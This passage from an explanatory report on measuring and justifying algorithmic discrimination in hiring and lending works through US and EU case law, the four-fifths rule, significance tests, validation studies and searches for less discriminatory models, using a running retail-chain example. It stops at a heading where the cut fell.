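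Even a complete list of applicants can be the wrong pool for measuring a disparity. Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977) concerned Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The Supreme Court accepted national figures on how many women the rule would exclude, because women who knew they were too small might never have applied.

In Europe, the pool has to consist of the people the disputed rule applies to. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, describe a case in which the Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to the whole of Germany. The court accepted Bavarian figures in a case about Bavarian civil servants. By the same reasoning, if the retail chain uses one model in every branch, the pool is everyone the model scored, and the chain can't defend itself by citing only the branch with the best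 numbers.

The analyst also has to choose which decision to measure. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), candidates for promotion at a state agency first had to pass a written test. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of its Black candidates and 14% of its white candidates, and argued that only this final result counted. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance of promotion, even though other Black candidates were promoted.

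The retail chain should therefore calculate separate ratios for the score, the interviews and the final offers. If its software only ranks people, the chain must also choose a cut-off for counting who passes, and the ratio may change with that choice.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest way to learn applicants' ethnicity is to ask them on a voluntary form that the recruiters never see. Some applicants will leave it blank. If those who fear discrimination do so more often than others, the rates calculated from the completed forms may be misleading.

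American employers with 100 or more employees have long had to report their workforce by race, sex and job category on Form EEO-1. On 23 July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish this report and five related ones. The reports count employees, not applicants, so an employer could still measure disparities in its hiring scores without them. But investigators would lose a standard set of figures to start from.

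Lenders have a harder time, because US rules require them to collect race and sex for mortgages but generally forbid them to ask for most other loans. They can instead infer race from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames with census data on neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 40% of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and her neighbourhood is home to three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that she is Black is 1.2/1.8, or 67%. An analyst can either label her Black or count her in the Black group with a weight of two-thirds.

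The method works poorly where groups share surnames, as many Black and white Americans do, and where they live in the same neighborhoods. It can also mislabel people who changed their names when they married. Such errors can hide a disparity. If the analyst mislabels a quarter of each group in the retail example, and the errors are unrelated to who was selected, the apparent rates become 28% and 23%. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.83 even though the chain's decisions haven't changed.

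Errors can also exaggerate a disparity. The method is most likely to mistake Black applicants for white ones if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If these applicants are also richer than average, the group labelled Black loses some of the people with the best chance of getting a loan.

In the European Union, the difficulty is more often legal. Sex and age are ordinary personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so an employer can usually compare men and women using its own files. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of data, which the regulation prohibits using unless an exception applies. Inferring ethnicity from surnames does not avoid this prohibition, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information are also sensitive.

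Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, permits providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It sets conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose.
- The provider limits access and re-use, and does not pass the data to anyone else.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
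- The provider records why it needed the data.

The provider is normally the software vendor, but the employer normally holds the applicants' files. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems outside the high-risk class. Anyone who wants to rely on this extension should check the consolidated text of the Act to see whether it was adopted. The United Kingdom has been more permissive. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) notes that British data protection law may allow organisations to use personal characteristics to review whether groups are treated equally.

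European privacy law is strict partly because the Second World War showed what a government can do with lists of people's origins. That is a serious reason for caution, but the strictness makes discrimination harder to prove. A European employer can check fairly easily whether its scores disadvantage women, but has much more trouble checking whether they disadvantage Roma applicants. Applicants have even less information than employers. In Kelly (2011), as in the Meister case, the Court of Justice gave a rejected candidate no right to the other candidates' files.

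### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

Under the four-fifths rule of the Uniform Guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The retail chain's ratio of 0.67 is well below that. To reach 0.8 without selecting fewer people from group A, the chain would have to select 96 people from group B instead of 80.

A significance test measures something else, namely how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if both groups really had the same prospects. The chain selected 260 of its 1,000 applicants, or 26%. At that rate it would have selected 104 people from group B, 24 more than it did. To see whether 24 is a lot, divide the gap between the selection rates by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance:

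z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 3.5

Chance would produce a z of 3.5 or more, in either direction, about four times in 10,000. Statisticians usually call a result significant when z exceeds 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance one time in twenty. The Supreme Court has used a looser formula. In Castaneda v. Partida (1977), a jury selection case, it wrote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It repeated this for hiring in Hazelwood.

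The rule and the test agree about the retail chain. They disagree if the company is much smaller or much larger:

| Applicants (A and B) | Selected (A and B) | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 180 and 80 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 3.5 | Adverse impact | Significant |
| 30 and 20 | 9 and 4 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.8 | Adverse impact | Not significant |
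| 60,000 and 40,000 | 18,000 and 11,400 | 30% and 28.5% | 0.95 | 5.1 | No adverse impact | Significant |

With 50 applicants, the rates are the same as before, but one more selection from group B would raise the ratio to 0.83. Chance would produce a gap like this more than 40% of the time. Condemning a selection procedure on such evidence would be unreasonable, and clearing it would be almost as unreasonable, because the test has little power to detect even a large disparity among so few people.

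With 100,000 applicants, chance is not a plausible explanation even for a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Group B has 360 fewer selections than it would at the common rate. The z of 5.1 is higher than the retail chain's only because there are so many applicants. Wachter and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a treatment can have a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter to a patient.

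The Guidelines allow a difference to count as adverse impact even when the ratio of selection rates is above 0.8, if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. They also allow a ratio below 0.8 not to count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. An analyst who reports only whether the ratio exceeds 0.8 has therefore not applied the Guidelines. It's better to report the numbers of people, the ratio with a confidence interval, and z.

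American courts disagree about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large. In Waisome v. Port Authority (1991), 90% of white candidates and 78% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.87, and the difference had a z of 2.7. The federal appeals court in New York held that the gap was not substantial enough, noting that it would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white ones had passed a drug test. The appeals court in Boston held that a statistically significant difference did not also have to be large.

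The Boston case also shows a quirk of the ratio. If 98% of one group and 99% of another pass a test, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.99, but the first group fails twice as often. People who lose their jobs for failing the test will care more about the failure rates.

The EEOC's planned withdrawal would remove the four-fifths rule from the agency's own interpretation of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency says this would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. Significance tests would remain in use because the courts adopted them independently of the Guidelines. New York City's rules on hiring software also use impact ratios.

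### Why European law has no fixed threshold

The Court of Justice of the European Union has never set a numerical threshold for how large a disparity must be. Wachter and colleagues found that it uses phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and they found few cases with clear percentages. The Court found a presumption of discrimination where 87% or 88% of the part-time workers affected by a rule were women. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that 60% would probably be "quite insufficient".

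One reason is that the directives set general standards, which each member state puts into its own law and its own courts apply. Another is that the same percentage can matter more in one case than in another. The Court of Justice accepts a smaller disparity as evidence of discrimination if it has persisted for a long time. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, has been more willing to find discrimination when the victims belong to a minority such as the Roma.

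Courts have also been wary of statistics themselves. Figures on disability or sexual orientation often don't exist, and an Advocate General warned of a "battle of numbers" that the side with the better experts would win. Sometimes the disadvantage is obvious without figures. In Schnorbus (2000), a German rule disadvantaged women by giving preference to applicants who had done compulsory military service, which only men had to do.

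Seymour-Smith (1999) shows how much room this leaves for judgment. Employees in the United Kingdom needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and 77.4% of men but 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court of Justice thought the difference did not appear considerable. The impact ratio was 0.89, which would also pass the four-fifths rule. But 31.1% of women failed the condition, compared with 22.6% of men, so women were about 38% more likely to fail it. When the case returned to the House of Lords, a majority found the disparity considerable, partly because it had lasted for years, but the government won by justifying the rule.

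In the same case, the Court of Justice said that the "best approach" to statistics is to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot satisfy the rule with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the Court's gold standard and complain that the Court has often failed to follow it. In many cases, it checked only whether most of the people who lost out were women.

This shortcut, called "negative dominance", works tolerably well for women, who are about half the population, but it can fail completely for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white employees and 10 Black employees, and a new rule harms all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones. Black employees make up only half of those harmed, so the rule passes the test because they are not a majority. The retail chain would also pass, since group B accounts for 320 of its 740 rejections, or 43%.

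### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues would start with a comparison that does not depend on the group's size. Demographic disparity exists if a group's share of the rejected applicants is larger than its share of the selected ones. Group B makes up 43% of the people the retail chain rejected and 31% of those it selected, so there is a disparity. This is mathematically equivalent to group B having a lower selection rate.

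They then add a condition. Conditional demographic disparity, a measure that they adapt from earlier work by Kamiran and colleagues, makes the comparison separately among people who share some attribute R:

share of group B among the rejected with R > share of group B among the selected with R

To see what a difference this can make, suppose the retail chain's applicants had applied to two departments:

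| Department | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 400 (40%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Head office | 20 of 200 (10%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| Total | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Group B does better than group A in both departments but worse overall, because three-quarters of its members applied to head office, which rejects nearly everyone, while two-thirds of group A applied to the warehouse. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If we calculate group B's share of the selected and of the rejected in each department, then average across departments, we get 43% of the selected and 39% of the rejected, so group A is now at a disadvantage.

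The best-known real case comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes in 1973. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Wachter and colleagues reanalysed figures for six departments and found that women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. When they conditioned on department, these shares became 42% and 40%.

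The result depends on the choice of R. If members of group B preferred office work, it is fair to compare them with other people who wanted office jobs, but if the chain's recruiters steered them away from the warehouse, conditioning on department hides the steering that a court should examine. Conditioning on career gaps would cause the same problem for the customer-service company, whose software deducts points for gaps. The analyst would compare women with gaps only with men who also have gaps, and the effect of the deduction would largely disappear from the figures.

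An organisation or a claimant can also search through attributes until one supports their case. Among 20 departments that treat everyone equally, we should expect about one to show a significant difference by chance. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group separately only if there was reason to suspect bias before anyone looked at the data, and otherwise combining the results. They leave the choice of attributes to the courts, which is consistent with their general view but gives little help to a company that has to choose before any lawsuit.

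In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained models on three standard datasets under a constraint of statistical parity, and assessed them with both plain and conditional measures. The same technique performed differently on each dataset. They concluded that whether an AI-assisted decision is legally fair depends on the case and its justification.

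### Whether a metric can express the legal test

"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated", by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, argues that automating the detection of discrimination would leave developers deciding matters that belong to courts and legislators. Before a European court can find indirect discrimination, it must decide how far the disputed rule reaches, which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and what evidence to admit. Judges settle these questions, some of which are political, case by case. A program would need the answers in advance, so its developer would have to supply them and could choose whichever metric made the system look best.

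"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" argues that AI makes measuring disparity more necessary, because people often notice when a person discriminates against them, whereas an applicant whose CV a model has filtered out may never learn of it. The paper calls for AI systems to produce standard statistics that serve as an early warning and that both sides can use in court. Its title therefore means that software can't make the final legal judgment. That seems right, and it is compatible with automating much of the evidence collection.

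American law does have a number, the four-fifths ratio, but it is a rule of thumb for deciding whether a practice deserves a closer look. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) describe in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* how computer scientists took this one part of the American doctrine, named it "disparate impact" and built it into popular software for testing fairness. The software treats the ratio as a standard to meet and leaves out the employer's justification and the search for alternatives.

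Because of this confusion, a developer may stop trying to reduce a disparity once the ratio reaches 0.81, or may weaken a defensible test because its ratio is 0.79. An employer who changes individual results just to get past 0.8 could be liable for disparate treatment, as New Haven was in Ricci.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law: Why the Law is not a Decision Tree* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) argues that a programmer could not write the law down as a set of main rules and exceptions. Statutes can look a bit like that, but courts reinterpret them as society changes, and they reason from the purpose of the law as well as its wording.

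Choosing a fairness metric also means taking a view about what justifies a difference between groups. Statistical parity is based on the view that a person's claim to a job doesn't depend on the outcomes recorded in the data, perhaps because the data are biased. Equalised odds treats those outcomes as a fair basis for the decision. It requires equal error rates, so that among people who would do the job well, the model wrongly rejects the same proportion of each group. Equal calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same success rate in every group. If the model gives people a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them should succeed in each group. When the groups' recorded success rates differ, a model generally cannot satisfy any two of these criteria at once, and somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than mathematics.

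Weerts and colleagues give the example of YS v NK, a case about an Austrian law that cut some unusually large pensions. Most of the people affected may well have been men, and a simple metric would have shown a disparity against them. The Advocate General thought the disparity would merely reflect that men still earned more and held more of the top jobs. The cut did not make that inequality worse, so it was easier to justify. A rule that cut unusually small pensions could produce the same percentage against women but deserve a very different answer.

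Sargeant and Magnusson reply, in effect, that lawyers can formalise more of the test than this suggests if they start from the law rather than from an existing metric. They work with British law and criticise the usual metrics for ignoring the difference between a true risk and a model's estimate of it. Write p for a person's true probability of, say, defaulting on a loan, and p̂ for the model's prediction. The estimation error is

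ε = p̂ − p

Their criterion, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same for every protected group among people with the same legitimate features, such as income and debts:

E[ε | protected group, legitimate features] = E[ε | legitimate features]

Suppose that among borrowers with the same income and debts, the true default risk is 10% for women and 12% for men, and a bank's model predicts 12% for everyone. The model satisfies conditional statistical parity because its predictions are the same for both groups. But it overstates women's risk by two percentage points and gets men's right, so it fails the new criterion. If the true risks were equal, the two criteria would be equivalent.

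This is an improvement in one respect, because it separates differences in the world from errors that a developer has introduced and can fairly be asked to reduce. But nobody can observe a person's true probability of default. Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge this, and suggest that courts reason about the true process in theory when they judge whether a decision was legitimate. Someone must also decide which features are legitimate. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that a postcode is a legitimate feature for pricing flood insurance but probably not for university admissions. That is sensible, but it is a legal argument that the formula cannot replace.

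Their criterion also fits direct discrimination badly. A bank that treats one sex worse because of a true difference in risk cannot defend itself by showing that its estimate is accurate, unless a specific exception applies. Even for indirect discrimination, they go too far in saying that disparities carry little legal weight until someone accounts for true differences. In Britain, claimants need not explain why a disparity exists under Essop, so group B's applicants could rely on the difference between 30% and 20% without knowing anyone's true ability. The chain could raise true differences in ability when it tried to justify its scores.

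## Justifying a disparity and searching for alternatives

Once an applicant has shown a disparity, the organisation has to justify using its score. The retail chain selected 30% of group A and 20% of group B, so it needs evidence that people with higher scores do the job better. It can still lose if another score would have served it equally well with a smaller gap between the groups.

Psychologists call this kind of evidence validation. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), available in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), contain the most detailed American standard for it. The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines, and the Justice Department would accept a practice that is merely helpful to the business. An employer that meets the older standard will almost certainly meet the Justice Department's too, so the older one is safer to follow.

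### Three kinds of validation

A criterion-related study compares people's scores with a measure of their job performance, called the criterion. The chain could run its model on the original applications of 300 current employees and compare the results with their sales or error rates. The relationship generally has to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This approach suits machine learning because developers usually train a scoring model to predict an outcome and can check its predictions against that outcome.

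A content study shows that a test is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for typists. It could probably support a skills test in which applicants for the customer-service jobs answer simulated complaints. The Guidelines rule out content studies for tests of traits such as intelligence, personality and leadership, and of skills that employees will learn on the job. A content study also cannot support a model that predicts performance from the wording of a CV, because the model doesn't sample the applicant's work.

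A construct study concerns a trait that is supposed to underlie good performance, such as patience. The employer must define the trait, show that the score measures it and show that people with more of it do the job better. The last step normally requires a criterion-related study too, and the Guidelines describe the whole effort as "extensive and arduous". A vendor whose software infers "resilience" from video interviews would have to complete all of these steps.

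| Study | What the employer must show | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict important parts of job performance | A review of the job; the reasons for choosing the criterion and the steps taken to keep it free of bias; the size and the race and sex make-up of the sample; average scores and performance for each group; correlations for each group and overall, before any statistical correction; a fairness study where feasible |
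| Content | The test represents important parts of the job | A job analysis listing tasks and their importance; evidence linking each part of the test to the work |
| Construct | The score measures a trait, and the trait matters for the job | A definition of the trait and its basis in psychological research; a job analysis; evidence for both links |

Every report must also describe the selection procedure completely, explain the cut-off and list the alternatives the employer investigated. An employer that bought its model may be unable to describe it completely. It can rely on the vendor's validity study if the study clearly shows validity, covers jobs with substantially the same work and examines fairness for the relevant groups. The vendor's reputation, marketing and number of customers are not evidence of validity.

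The drafters also knew about the problem that machine-learning developers call overfitting. If a researcher tries many predictors and keeps the few that happen to work, or picks the best weights for one sample, the correlation in that sample will be too high. Training a model does this on a much larger scale. The remedy, unchanged since 1978, is to measure the correlation on people whose data wasn't used in training. But if the vendor retrains the model every month, last year's study covers a score that is no longer in use.

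The evidence an employer needs also depends on how it uses the score. A study may be good enough to support a pass mark but not a ranking, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. Many AI systems rank everyone by default, so their users need the stronger evidence.

### What a correlation of 0.30 is worth

Suppose the chain finds a correlation of 0.30 between its scores and later performance. If half of all applicants would succeed in the job and the chain selects the top 26% by score, what share of the people it selects will succeed?

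Assume that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The top 26% then begins 0.64 standard deviations above the mean score, and the people in it average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by the correlation gives their expected performance, which is 0.30 × 1.25, or about 0.37 standard deviations above the mean. The share who land in the better half is

P(success | selected) = (1/0.26) ∫ φ(x) Φ(0.30x / √(1 − 0.30²)) dx ≈ 0.65

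where x runs from 0.64 upwards, φ is the bell curve and Φ(z) is the share of people below z on it.

Of the 260 people the chain selects, 169 would succeed, compared with 130 if it selected by lottery. But of the 740 people it rejects, 331 (45%) would also have succeeded. A correlation of 0.30 is useful to an employer who hires in bulk, but it is weak evidence about any one applicant.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to this usefulness. A correlation of 0.30 is significant with as few as 44 employees. With 4,300 employees, a correlation of 0.03 would also be significant, but it would give the chain only 134 successful hires, four more than the lottery. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they call for close review of a score that has a large adverse impact and a low correlation in a large sample.

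### Whether the score predicts equally well for both groups

A score can predict performance well overall and still be wrong about one group. Psychologists check for this by fitting one equation to all the employees who have both a score and a performance rating:

rating = a + b·score + c·B + d·(B × score) + error

B is 1 for employees from group B and 0 for everyone else. If c and d are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. If only c differs from zero, one group does better or worse than its scores suggest, by the same amount at every score. If d differs from zero, the score separates good from bad performers more sharply in one group than in the other.

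Suppose that, on a five-point scale, ratings rise by 0.03 for each point of score in both groups, but c is 0.3. At a score of 60, employees from group A average 3.2 and those from group B average 3.5. An applicant from group B with a score of 50 should therefore perform as well as one from group A with 60. A single cut-off would reject people from group B who would do better than some selected from group A. The Guidelines call this unfairness, but they do not treat a gap in scores as unfair if it matches a gap in performance, however large.

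When a study finds unfairness, the Guidelines let the employer replace the test, revise it, or change how it uses the scores so that people with the same chance of success have the same chance of selection. Separate cut-offs for each group would be the most direct way to change how the scores are used, but Congress has since forbidden them for employment tests.

Most employers have too few people to run the study properly. If the chain hired everyone it selected, it would have 180 employees from group A and 80 from group B, and would usually miss a difference smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation in performance. It would also have no ratings for anyone it rejected, which narrows the range of scores in the study, perhaps more in one group than the other, and can produce misleading evidence of unfairness. The Guidelines generally excuse small employers from the study and place the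 duty on large ones and on test developers.

Biased ratings are a worse problem because more data doesn't fix them. Suppose the two groups do the job equally well, but supervisors mark everyone in group B down by 0.3. A model trained on those ratings will learn to give group B lower scores if it has any inputs that differ between the groups. In the validation study, low scores then go with low ratings, c is near zero, and the model passes. A score that correctly treated the groups as equal would fail, because group B's ratings would be 0.3 lower than its scores predicted, so the study would lead the employer towards the biased model.

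The Supreme Court recognized part of this problem in Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975). A paper mill had validated its tests against supervisors' rankings of their workers, and the Court objected that nobody could know what the supervisors had been judging. The Guidelines require employers to examine ratings for bias and to keep test scores away from the people who do the rating. They also accept more objective measures, such as output, errors, lateness, absence and length of service. These are less open to bias, but not free of it. A supervisor who gives one group the worst shifts will lower that group's sales and shorten its service. An analyst cannot detect any of this from the scores and ratings alone, and must find out how the workplace produced them.

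### European proportionality

A validity study addresses only part of the European test. In Bilka (1986), a German department store had excluded most part-time workers from its pension scheme. Since that case, the Court of Justice has required a practice with a disparate effect to meet a real business need, to be appropriate for meeting it and to be necessary. A correlation of 0.30 would help the retail chain show appropriateness but would do little to show necessity.

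Kalliri (2017) shows the difference. Greece required police recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The Court accepted that the police need to be able to do their work, and that some of it takes physical strength. But height isn't necessarily linked to strength, and Greece could have tested physical ability directly, with less disadvantage to women. A criterion study might well have found some correlation between height and performance in arrests, and it would not have saved the rule. (The American Supreme Court had made a similar point about prison guards in Dothard.)

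European law gives cost less weight than the Justice Department's reading of American law does. In Hill and Stapleton (1998), a case about job-sharing in the Irish civil service, the Court held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely by the expense of avoiding it. A practice can also fail the justification test even if no alternative would work as well. In CHEZ, the case about the electricity meters hung out of reach in a Roma district, the Court told the national judge to consider whether the harm to residents was disproportionate to the aim of preventing fraud.

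In the retail chain's case, a European judge could weigh 39 additional successful hires against the 24 places that group B loses compared with equal selection rates. The chain can calculate both numbers with a fairness model, but no formula converts one into the other, so the chain has to persuade the judge that the additional hires justify the lost places.

### Many models with the same accuracy

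For an AI score, the less discriminatory alternative may be another version of the same model.

Training a model involves many arbitrary choices, such as which records go into the training set and which random numbers the computer starts from. Different choices can produce a model that is right just as often but wrong about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. If the new model's mistakes fall less heavily on group B, it has a smaller disparate impact. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it unless they look.

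They argue that the law should therefore impose a duty to search for less discriminatory models. In a lawsuit, an employer or lender defending its model would have to show that it made a reasonable search before putting the model into use. Regulators would separately require companies to search for such models and use them. Developers already build and compare many versions of a model, so comparing disparity as well would be a modest burden. A rejected applicant seldom has the data, money or computing power to do the search. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that the straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model, a large part of its training data, or both.

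No court had ruled on a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives when Black and colleagues wrote, and under Title VII the text of the 1991 Act is an obstacle to their argument because it requires the complaining party to prove the alternative. They respond by treating the search as part of the employer's own justification. This has some logic, since it is odd to call a model necessary when an afternoon of computing would have found an equally good one with a smaller disparity. Their position also has support in the Guidelines, which make an investigation of alternatives part of every validity study. Still, the argument is stronger as a case for a new rule than as a reading of the present statute. In the EU it is hardly needed, since the employer must prove necessity anyway.

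### How a search runs

A careful search has four steps:

1. The developer decides how to measure business performance and disparity, and how much performance the company would give up. It does this before training anything.
2. It trains many candidates, varying the random numbers, the sample of records, the inputs, the settings or the outcome that the model predicts.
3. It measures each candidate on data that played no part in the training, and discards those that perform too badly.
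4. It chooses among the rest and checks the winner on a further set of data, because the best of many candidates is partly lucky.

Suppose the retail chain does this and ends up with four candidates. Each selects 260 people.

| Model | Correlation with performance | Successful hires | Selected from A and B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.30 | 169 | 180 and 80 | 0.67 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.30 | 169 | 174 and 86 | 0.74 |
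| Candidate 2 | 0.28 | 167 | 165 and 95 | 0.86 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.27 | 165 | 171 and 89 | 0.78 |
| Candidate 4 | 0.20 | 156 | 156 and 104 | 1.00 |

The chain can drop candidate 3 because candidate 2 has less disparity and performs better. It has no good reason to keep the current model, since candidate 1 performs as well with less disparity. Candidates 1, 2 and 4 form what economists call a Pareto frontier, along which any further cut in disparity reduces performance. Compared with the current model, candidate 2 yields two fewer successful hires and gives group B fifteen more places. Candidate 4 yields thirteen fewer successful hires.

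Whether candidate 2 is a legal alternative depends on how close its performance must be to count as "equally effective", and American authorities have never settled that. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that courts reject merely speculative alternatives but have accepted that an alternative may bring some administrative cost. The housing department told lenders in 2020 that they need not bear "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

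*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) found that few financial institutions apply rigid rules, but three tolerances recur. Some accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model. Others accept one within the current model's margin of error, or one that performs better than an earlier version of the company's system. Candidate 2 would meet the first tolerance because the share of selected people who succeed falls from 65% to 64%, but Candidate 4 would not because the share falls to 60%.

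Changing a model's inputs can matter more than retraining it. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of a lender that uses gross income, which understates what elderly applicants have to live on because more of their income may be untaxed. Counting the extra value of untaxed income removes this disadvantage and measures ability to repay more accurately.

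### Proving that no better model exists

Failing to find a less discriminatory model proves little if the search wasn't thorough. Gillis and colleagues designed a method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is high enough. The method solves an optimisation problem over all such models rather than sampling some of them. It either returns a less discriminatory model or certifies that no linear model meets the conditions.

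Two conditions represent business necessity. An alternative model counts only if, compared with the current model, it refuses no larger a share of the people who would repay and approves no larger a share of the people who would default. Gillis and colleagues derive these conditions from a simple account of profit. If a default costs the lender L and a repaid loan earns it R, the lender should approve anyone whose probability of repaying is at least L/(L + R). For a $1,000 loan that earns $200 if repaid and loses the full $1,000 if not, the threshold is 83%. Keeping both error rates from rising protects the lender's profit. Matching the current model's overall accuracy might not, because an alternative could refuse fewer good borrowers but approve more bad ones.

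They tested the method on consumer finance data and found that it could detect and reduce unnecessary discrimination in some cases. A certificate that no alternative exists covers only linear models with the given inputs, on the given data and for the chosen measure of disparity, which might be the gap in refusals of good borrowers rather than in approvals. A claimant could still propose a different kind of model or a better way to measure income.

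Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, raise a more basic difficulty. After a lawsuit begins, both sides can see the old data on which the company built its model and the new data on the people since scored with it. Anyone can then write a rule that is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, by selecting every past applicant who succeeded and the same share of each group among the new ones. That rule would be useless for future applicants and no court would take it seriously, but a very flexible model can do much the same thing less obviously.

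Developers normally guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they have held back, but none may be left by the time of a trial. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to project how a model would perform rather than rely on its measured performance. They define an alternative as a model "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate with significantly less disparity, so deciding whether a model qualifies requires a judgment of reasonableness. If a company used a simple model because it had little data, and the claimant offers a very large neural network that scores better on every measure, the court should doubt the neural network.

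Companies sometimes argue that any cut in disparity must cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues show how rarely that is mathematically true. Let utility be the share of good applicants selected minus λ times the share of bad applicants selected, where λ expresses how much the company minds a bad hire. Write n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ for the numbers of good and bad applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ for the groups' success rates, with group 1's the higher. A rule with no disparity can match the current model's utility as long as that utility is no higher than

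U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Suppose 55% of the retail chain's 600 applicants from group A and 42.5% of its 400 applicants from group B would succeed, which makes 500 good applicants and 500 bad ones. With λ = 1, the limit is 1 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.90. The chain's current model selects 169 of the good applicants and 91 of the bad ones, so its utility is 0.34 − 0.18, or about 0.16, far below the limit at which the trade-off becomes unavoidable.

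The theorem refutes the claim that a disparity is mathematically unavoidable for the chain. But it doesn't provide a better model, because the rule with no disparity may require knowing in advance who will succeed.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a fast method can get as close to the optimum as desired, at least when a company knows the whole population it selects from. If the law ignores trivial improvements, a company therefore has a poor excuse if it fails to find a good model because the optimum is hard to compute.

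Simple searches had more modest results in their experiments. For each type of model and search, they trained 10,000 versions, drew up to 100 at random, picked the one with the least disparity on one set of data and measured its disparity on another. On a large census dataset about income, the search cut the gap in selection rates by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate. Random forests also gained utility, while logistic regression models lost some. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction. A less discriminatory model may almost always exist, but retraining alone won't always find one worth using.

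When Laufer and colleagues searched among random forests on the census data, the model they chose had the least disparity on fresh data in only 30% to 37% of searches. On the German data, the figure was about 1% or lower. A company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues argue against penalizing the company for this, and they are right if its records show that the rejected model looked no better at the time.

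A company searching for a less discriminatory model also has to decide when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule based on cost. If training one more model costs c, and the company values a cut of one percentage point in disparity at b, it should stop when the expected cut from the next model falls below c/b. At $200 a model and $10,000 a point, that is 0.02 percentage points. The company can't observe the expected cut, but the paper's algorithm calculates an upper bound on it that holds with high probability, and the company can show the result to a court.

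On credit and housing data, gains fell to hundredths of a percent per additional model after about 60 models, and in several cases were extremely small after fewer than ten. These results largely resolve the concern that a duty to search would never end. The guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so it doesn't establish that the company chose the right inputs. It also doesn't establish that $10,000 is a fair price for a point of disparity, and a company that set the price at $100 could stop searching almost immediately.

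### Upstart and Earnest

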